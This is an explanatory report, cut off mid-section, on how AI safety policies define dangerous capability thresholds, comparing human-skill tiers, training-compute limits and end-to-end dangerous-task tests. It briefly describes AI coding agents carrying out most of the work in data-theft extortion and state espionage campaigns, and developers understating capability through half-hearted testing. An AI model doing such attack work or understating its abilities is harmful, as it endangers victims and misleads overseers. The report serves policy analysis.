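# Defining dangerous AI capability thresholds without reference to human skill levels

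## Capability thresholds and their novice and expert tiers

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or scrutiny. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place before taking some further step, such as releasing the model to the public. A company can write this rule before anyone knows which model will trigger it, and can avoid adding unnecessary safeguards to models that cannot do X.

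Most leading AI companies now have rules of this kind. In the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to define the points at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites both and adds that legislation such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly requires companies to have such policies.

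Capability thresholds are often human-referenced, meaning that they are defined by human skill. A company may ask whether its model could help a novice make a known weapon, or whether the model could do an expert's work. Critics think these reference points are too imprecise, and researchers, companies and lawmakers have based other thresholds on training effort, completed tasks, estimated harm, the demands of tasks or the pace of AI progress. Judging whether any of these works better is harder than the criticism suggests, partly because there is a real argument for the human tiers.

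### What a threshold can measure

Most of the vocabulary comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Oxford. They define a threshold in general as a point, fixed in advance, above which further mitigations become necessary. Risk, for them, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The main types differ in the quantity that the line runs through:

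- A training compute threshold concerns the computational resources that went into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.
- A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, together with the mitigations that would be adequate for it.
- A risk threshold concerns the probability and severity of harm.

These quantities differ in how directly they relate to harm. Compute is an input to training, and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Capability is a property of the finished model. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what they attempt, and how good the defenses are. A model may therefore breach a risk threshold if anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but stay below it if only a company's own staff can use it, even though its capabilities are the same in both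 cases.

Schuett and colleagues point out that the definition of a capability threshold is disputed. Some practitioners mean a capability paired with its mitigations, as in the list above. Others mean the capability alone, and treat the mitigations as the response once a model crosses the threshold. The narrower usage makes thresholds easier to compare because it separates what a model can do from what anyone should do about it. A related term, "red line", refers to capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations, although it also has no universally accepted definition.

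### The tiers in current policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the Critical level must also have safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

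OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry is the clearest example of a novice tier. A model reaches it by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and counts assistance as counterfactual only to the extent that it goes beyond what the person could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

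Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets a similar lower tier in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The tier covers systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain automatic filters on dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions from the filters, continual searches for ways around the filters, and security controls on the model itself. A separate, higher threshold covers help with novel weapons.

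Both companies revise these documents often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest version listed when the company updated its policy page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025, and may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

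OpenAI was still applying the existing framework two weeks later. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, the company judged that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore, under the conditional rule, required stronger safeguards. That threshold does not refer to novices or experts. It concerns whether a model, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Companies thus choose to use human tiers in some domains and not in others, sometimes within one document.

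### The complaint against human tiers

The groups are loosely defined. Someone with an undergraduate science degree could be a biologist with two years of laboratory work or a mathematician who has never handled a pipette. OpenAI narrows the group with the word "relevant" but does not specify how relevant. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes resources more than skill, although Anterola and colleagues take it to imply a similar level of expertise. The terms for the amount of help, "meaningful" and "significantly", are also unquantified. Baselines differ too, with OpenAI using the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic naming no baseline in its wording for the lower tier.

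A second difficulty is that models do not acquire skills in the same order as people. A person who can explain advanced virology has usually spent years in a laboratory, so the explanation is decent evidence of practical skill, but the same may not be true of a model. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and note that the early obstacles are largely informational, which is where language models help most. The later ones are physical or depend on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire by practice. Existing tests mostly cover the informational stages. A model could therefore score like a specialist on written questions and still leave a novice unable to do the laboratory work, and the phrase "helps a novice" does not specify which of those facts should determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

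Two competent evaluators can therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic came close to conceding this in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the report on testing that accompanies the model's release), when it wrote of its lower biological threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Anterola and colleagues quote this passage and read it as an admission that the threshold is too under-specified to judge. The passage still matters for the current policy. Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, but the operative phrase in the lower tier is the same in version 3.4 as in the version in force that April.

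The same problem arises outside biology. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also used a human tier, setting a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. In the policy's update log for February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

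The vagueness has probably done little harm so far at the lower biological tier, because both companies have been cautious when in doubt. Anthropic declared the threshold provisionally crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold but treated the model as High. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and held its overall chemical and biological judgment "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the lower tier's protections, "treating it as" a model with those capabilities.

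But companies choose to be this cautious, and the wording of the thresholds doesn't require it. A developer under more commercial pressure could read the same wording, run much the same tests and conclude that its model falls short. Outsiders would struggle to show otherwise, because companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its policy, which leaves open how a developer should establish that a model has passed a threshold. It says that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

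### The defense

In the misuse cases that the biological thresholds address, the attackers are people, so what a person of modest skill could do with a model's help is very close to what a safety policy is trying to prevent. A count of training operations or a score on a reasoning test is a less direct measure of that danger.

OpenAI's framework briefly links each threshold to a risk. For the novice threshold, the risk is a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terror attacks by non-state groups using known agents. The reasoning seems to be that far more people have a basic technical background than have specialist training, so a model that brings a known weapon within their reach enlarges the pool of possible attackers. For the expert threshold, the risk is the spread of the ability to create new agents that could kill millions. On this reading, the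 tiers differ in the kind of risk as well as in difficulty, since the novice tier is mainly about how often attacks might happen and the expert tier about how bad one could be.

The tiers also specify which attackers a safeguard has to stop. For its lower tier, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument about individual users and relatively small teams, with precautions against opportunistic theft of the model. A filter that stops a lone graduate may not stop a well-funded program, and without a specified attacker, the filter's designers would have to guess whom to defend against.

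This argument seems to show that an estimate of danger must include people somewhere, but it does not follow that the threshold itself should be defined by a phrase such as "basic technical background". An evaluator could describe the attacker in a separate risk model and set the threshold on something easier to measure. The most direct test of a human tier is an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the AI model and others attempt it without. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using the model. Nobody can ethically run such a study on a real weapon, so even this test relies on a safer stand-in.

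The argument also does not apply to every human-referenced threshold. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI sets the High level at an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a highly performant "mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline. That scenario has no attacker, so the engineer serves only as a unit of measurement, and the choice of that unit has to be justified.

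### Five alternatives and three tests

The alternatives place the line on something other than a level of human skill:

- A threshold on training compute applies to any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations.
- A threshold on end-to-end tasks applies once a model can carry out a complete dangerous operation, from first step to final goal, for example in a simulated computer network.
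- A threshold on expected harm multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, adds up the results over the ways of causing harm, and limits the total.
- A threshold on cognitive demands rates how much of each mental ability a dangerous task requires and compares those ratings with the model's estimated level on the same scales.
- A threshold on the speed of AI progress applies when AI capabilities start to improve markedly faster than their earlier trend.

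Some thresholds that don't refer to human skill levels are already in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company maintains alongside its Preparedness Framework, depends on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic counts a doubling in the rate of AI progress as one way of crossing its threshold for automated research, if automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling.

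The first of three tests for comparing the options is validity, or how well a threshold separates models that could contribute to serious harm from models that could not. A threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model or by burdening a harmless one. A threshold that sorts models well one year may also sort them badly later if developers change how they build them.

Resistance to gaming matters once something depends on the result. A developer games a threshold when it changes the measurement without changing the danger, for instance by testing a model half-heartedly so that it appears weaker than it is. Gaming need not be deliberate. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or otherwise, to stay below a threshold. Loose wording makes this easier because a developer can reinterpret the threshold without changing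 the test results.

A capability threshold is usable for regulation if an outsider can check it in time to act on the result. The regulator needs access to the evidence, a procedure that a second evaluator could repeat, and a result that arrives before the decision it informs. Time has become a constraint, and uplift studies with human participants are slow. In 2025, OpenAI argued that more frequent releases called for evaluations that could keep pace, with slower and deeper studies to check them periodically.

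A threshold can pass one of these tests and fail another. Training compute is the clearest example. It is easy to measure, but the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed widely agreed that it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

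## Setting the threshold by training compute

Training compute is easy to measure because it depends mostly on two numbers that a developer always knows. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. For an ordinary language model the count is roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

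The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The computer first multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the same figure. That is almost four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but well under the 10^26 threshold in the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order.

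An auditor can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100 chip running at its peak rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 would have taken about 200,000 A100s a week, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their peak. If the two counts differ greatly, the developer needs to explain why.

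Outsiders often have neither set of numbers. In those cases, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out 22 more. A regulator that could demand the figures would not have this problem. Estimates based on test scores also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts ability, because they are based on that assumption.

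Sources differ on which operations to count as training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text and then post-train it, for instance to follow instructions. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). They also argue that because other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, a regulator would have to keep remeasuring its compute. The EU AI Act's explanatory text also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. In 2024 the choice made little difference to the total, but it matters more now.

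### The case for a first filter

The link between compute and danger has three steps. Researchers have found that a model's loss (its error when predicting text) falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models are more useful to someone who wants to misuse them, and people rely on them more widely, so their failures matter more. Each step is only a tendency, and Heim and Koessler accept that this makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Their case for using it rests largely on its practical advantages.

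The most important advantage of a compute threshold is probably that it can be applied before a model is trained. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so a developer plans it carefully and can estimate the compute in advance. A regulator can then ask for strong protection against theft while the model is still in training. A regulator could not base that request on a capability test, because there is no finished model to test.

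Training compute is also fairly easy for outsiders to check. Companies that rent out computing power can see how much of it a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. A capability test usually requires access to the model, and a regulator may need to repeat the test to trust the result.

Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing bill at about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, using an optimistic rental price and leaving out staff and experiments. Most startups and university groups fall below such a threshold without having to prove anything. A developer who cuts compute to stay under it, while keeping the same training method, generally gets a weaker model.

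Heim and Koessler think that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, capability tests and a risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. In their view, crossing the threshold does not itself show that a model is dangerous. They propose that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and more reversible the duties that depend on it should be. A regulator could require some precautions before the results are in, such as security for the model's weights, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Other fields already work this way; the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the risk in detail.

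The validity test should therefore check whether almost all models below the compute threshold are safe, rather than whether compute ranks all models accurately. Making the developer of a harmless model do some paperwork and testing is a tolerable error. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody is obliged to examine models below the threshold.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledges that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If a new danger appears first in the most advanced models, a threshold that covers the biggest training runs will catch it. Developments since 2024 have made this claim harder to defend.

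### How quickly the required compute falls

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of ability each year, and models with abilities that once required more compute than the threshold begin to fall below it.

Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. A model that takes C operations to train today will take C / r^t after t years, so its requirement falls to a fixed threshold T when t = log(C/T) / log(r). If the requirement falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need less than 10^25 after about 2.1 years. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then no longer cover a new model with the same abilities.

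The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data on 231 models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. More recent estimates are mostly faster. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. The median trend across the levels is about sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment is about sixtyfold.

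| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026, low end | 2× | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, original estimate | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026, high end | 50× | 7 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 months |

These rates are all uncertain. Developers often keep their compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. With so few data points, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which would imply an improvement of more than 200 million-fold if it continued for a year. Epoch AI also reports a criticism of its earlier method which, if correct, means the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.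 It still thinks "several times per year" is a reasonable reading, partly because simple comparisons agree. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on a common test of general knowledge, which implies an improvement of roughly two- to fivefold a year.

Smaller developers may catch up more slowly than the headline rates suggest, because some improvements save more compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer working well below the frontier might therefore gain less from the same discovery. This is weak reassurance, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, ten million times below the EU threshold.

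Heim and Koessler respond to the problem of drift by pointing out that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to lower the threshold. They also argue that the threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves, and perhaps more slowly, because society may get better at defending itself and an ability that is dangerous one year could be less so three years later. Both points are fair, but the first depends heavily on the rate of improvement. A regulator that revises its rules every two years could probably keep up if the compute needed fell threefold a year. If it fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 100 times too high by the time the regulator acted.

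Lowering the threshold also brings in the small developers that the filter was supposed to exclude, which Heim and Koessler recognize as a dilemma. They also consider measuring "effective compute", which multiplies the actual operations by the efficiency gained since some reference model. In principle, this would correct for the drift. But researchers have not agreed on which kind of performance to use for the comparison, and an outsider would need to know a good deal about a company's private methods, so Heim and Koessler advise against using it for regulation.

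The drift also affects how widely an ability spreads. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, anything the leading models can do is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. By then the compute filter will have flagged the first model with a dangerous ability and its developer will have tested it, but later models with the same ability may be neither flagged nor tested.

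### Reasoning training

Efficiency gains would be manageable if they came only as a steady trend, but reasoning training was more of a jump. After pre-training, the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers and rewards it for solving them. The model learns to produce long chains of intermediate steps before it answers.

OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model of this kind, was probably built on its earlier GPT-4o. Epoch AI compared the two in a 2025 article with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of PhD-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks performance would have barely changed if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pre-training.

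Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain from reasoning models as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. It fits a curve of score against pre-training compute for earlier GPT models, finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divides that by GPT-4o's compute. The ratio is about nine on the science questions and around ten across several tests and models.

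As a result, a fixed compute threshold can miss a model that scores as well as one it covers. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if reasoning training added 20%, o1 would come to less than 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet o1's science score is what the curve would predict for an older kind of model trained with about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover such a model but miss o1.

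The tenfold figure needs some caution because it relies on a guess about which model o1 was built from, and because the gains vary by subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains were in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is not obvious where planning a biological attack would fall in this range. Finding flaws in software is closer to the fields with the largest gains, since a computer can check whether an attack on a test system works.

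Heim and Koessler anticipated something like this. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth five to twenty times as much training compute, and they suggest that a regulator could leave room for such improvements by setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower. The early reasoning models used up roughly that margin. Heim and Koessler also predicted that these improvements would rarely let a model overtake one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and a tenfold gain is consistent with this. Their advice to count only pre-training compute has held up less well. Epoch AI and its co-writers reported that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Such fast growth from a small base cannot last long, but it is no longer safe to assume that post-training compute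 is negligible.

Compute has also become a worse guide to which model is the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at useful tasks such as coding and search. In an illustration with round numbers, new methods allowed $2 million of post-training and $20 million of pre-training to match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it knew how to apply the new methods at scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the leading models' yearly gains on its combined index of abilities nearly doubled after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Most of the best models over that period used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

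For a filter, whether capable models fall below the threshold matters more than GPT-5 outranking GPT-4.5, and there is some evidence that they do. Epoch AI judges that o1 and o3 were probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini, were probably below it. On one test of open-ended answers, o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The test did not measure weapons capabilities, but it shows that by early 2025 a model below the EU threshold could compete on some tasks with one several times above it.

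### Compute spent when the model runs

The o1 results mix two effects, because the model had extra training and also spent longer on each answer. A count of training operations leaves out the compute used to answer. A user can increase that compute by letting a model write a longer chain of reasoning, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of setting thresholds by training compute, since more compute spent on answering could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it.

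Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The thinking version improved on its predecessor by as much as would be expected from about ten times the training compute, with individual results ranging from one to a hundred times. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which suggests a factor of about three for each, since the two effects multiply. With extended thinking, the model produced ten to twenty times as much text.

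So in this case, it took at least ten times more running compute to match the effect of three times more training compute. At this rate, matching a thousandfold increase in training compute would take a millionfold increase in running compute or more. Gains may also stop long before that. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual running compute might not be able to use most of it. However, it also shows one set of test results that kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase, and researchers are working on raising the limit. The evidence supports adding perhaps an order of magnitude to the ability of a model under the threshold. A larger gain is plausible for some tasks but uncertain.

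The cost of this extra effort is also falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continued, an attempt that costs $100,000 in running compute today would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years. A filter based only on training compute would not account for this drop.

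Adding the compute used to run a model to the threshold would not be simple, because the total would depend partly on how people use the model. The same weights could be below the threshold for a student asking short questions and above it for a company running thousands of attempts at one problem. A regulator could add a second, lower threshold to bring more models to its attention, but that would again increase the number of developers involved. Tools cause a similar problem. Access to a web browser or a coding environment can make a model much more capable, as Epoch AI points out with the example of Anthropic's Claude Code, but it adds nothing to the training compute count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers much the same problems, and also describes using larger models to train smaller ones as a way for developers to stay under the threshold.

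Even so, Epoch AI and its co-writers don't recommend abandoning compute. They expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models with the highest compute, and they think compute can still help identify models for closer examination. But they worry that the operations regulators count may be a shrinking part of what makes a model capable, which would make compute less reliable even for this limited purpose.

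### Hooker's objections

The most sustained criticism of compute thresholds, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), predates reasoning models. It calls the thresholds that existed at the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Some of its objections apply to compute in general, and others only to how governments had used it.

Much of the argument concerns small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. These examples compare models by parameter count, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as a 120-billion-parameter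 model trained on one trillion. The examples show that parameter count is a bad measure, but they are weaker evidence against compute. They also don't show that a compute threshold missed anything dangerous, since the models involved were all far below 10^25 FLOP.

Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss quite well, but they have a mixed record of predicting when a particular ability will appear, which is what a regulator wants to know. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically or appeared suddenly. Many of the published relationships are based on fewer than a hundred models. So nobody could have derived 10^25 or 10^26 from evidence about danger, and Hooker notes that no government had published a justification for either number.

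Heim and Koessler largely agree about the uncertainty, but take it as a reason to test the largest models. If no one can predict what the next large training run will produce, a rule requiring its developer to test the model is worth having, even if the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They describe the choice of threshold as a choice about caution. A threshold above the current frontier covers only the models most likely to bring surprises, while one below it gives a wider margin of safety but creates more unnecessary work. The number therefore reflects how much error a government will accept in each direction. That is a reasonable argument for using it to select models for testing, but it would not justify using the same number to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

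Training compute can be hard to count. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and rules written in terms of FLOP may not specify whether the unused parts count. Many products combine several models or start from a model that another company trained, and it is unclear whose operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler think the details of the method are not critical while frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% error equals about seven weeks of growth. Small errors therefore matter little, but for a product made of several models, a different reading of the rule could change the total several times over.

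The two sides come closest to agreement on specialized models. The executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one such model exceeded this threshold by a factor of six without seeming clearly riskier than earlier ones, and that several others were within a factor of ten of it. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biological design tools. These tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more groups can build them, and data quality matters more to what they can do. A government worried about them will therefore need another way to find them.

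Hooker also objects that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. This is arguably correct for a threshold that only selects which models to examine, because nobody can know whether the safety training works without examining the model, though it would be a serious defect in a measure of danger.

Instead of a fixed number, Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry governments. The index could track those risks better than compute does, and a steady supply of models would help new government institutes build their skills. But no one would know whether a model was in the group until its developer had run the tests and other companies had reported their results, so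 the proposal loses the early warning that was compute's main advantage. A fixed share is also unrelated to the number of dangerous models, which could be none in one year and a quarter of the total in another.

### How many models a threshold catches

A fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models as methods improve, but it also catches more models as companies spend more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median for 10^26 FLOP is 81. The number of models added each year also grows, so the burden on a regulator would increase faster than linearly.

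Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches broadly similar results with a different method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates how many other models will come close to it. Its median is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Interpolating between those figures gives roughly 120 at the end of 2028, somewhat above the other forecast. The range is wide even for 2027, from about 10 models in the cautious scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would count more.

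Many of these models will come from companies with fewer resources than today's leaders. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about half as much in 2026. A fixed threshold would then spare fewer small developers, and a regulator would spend more and more of its time on models well behind the frontier.

One response is to let the threshold move with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model within one order of magnitude of that run. The number of covered models stays almost flat, with a median of 14 to 16 a year and a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A government office could examine fifteen models a year in depth, but it is hard to imagine one doing so for 165. Heim and Koessler mention the same kind of rule as an option.

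The workload becomes manageable because the rule quickly stops covering older levels of ability. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and the threshold rises with it, while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold. The compute needed to match today's leading model then falls twelvefold a year relative to the threshold. It starts at ten times the threshold and drops below it after about eleven months, compared with about two years under a fixed threshold with the same starting margin. If today's leading model could help someone build a weapon, a model trained a year later to match it probably could too, but its developer would not have to report it.

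Whether that is acceptable depends on what the filter is for. A relative threshold seems better for finding new dangers early, because it focuses attention on the models most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. Keeping track of everyone who can produce an ability already known to be dangerous would instead require lowering the threshold over time, which would bring in more small developers each year, so a single compute threshold can't serve both purposes.

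## Setting the threshold by success at a complete dangerous task

A compute threshold can pick out models for testing, but a developer or regulator still has to decide which test results count as dangerous. One option is to have the model attempt a complete harmful operation in a realistic but safe setting. If it reaches the final goal, it has crossed the threshold, whoever might use it later. The evaluator doesn't have to define a novice or decide how much help is "meaningful", because the model completes the whole operation itself.

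This approach suits cybersecurity best because evaluators can build a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and let a model attack it without harming anyone. They can't do the same with a biological weapon. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes completing a full synthesis cycle, but the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use substitute tasks, such as predicting how mutations change the activity of a human protein.

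### Why test the whole operation

Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, finds that models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analyzing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. It based its *CyScenarioBench* tests on this observation, and concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. They seem more likely to overestimate it, since a test that hides these failures would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

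It is hard to infer how often a model will complete a dangerous operation from how often it gets single steps right. Suppose an operation has 32 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time and can't retry. It will finish the operation 0.95^32 of the time, or about 19%. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it will finish about 72% of the time. An improvement that would barely show up on a test of single steps nearly quadruples the completion rate. Real models can retry failed steps, so the formula won't hold exactly, and an evaluator who wants to know the completion rate is better off measuring it.

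Some evidence also suggests that the user's skill matters less than it used to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and extort money from them. In the other case, which Anthropic reported that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers were at opposite ends of the skill range, and the model did much of the work for both. A threshold based on the completed operation would treat the two cases alike.

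### The wordings at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and a model can reach each in two ways. It reaches High by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) without human help, for flaws of every severity, in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

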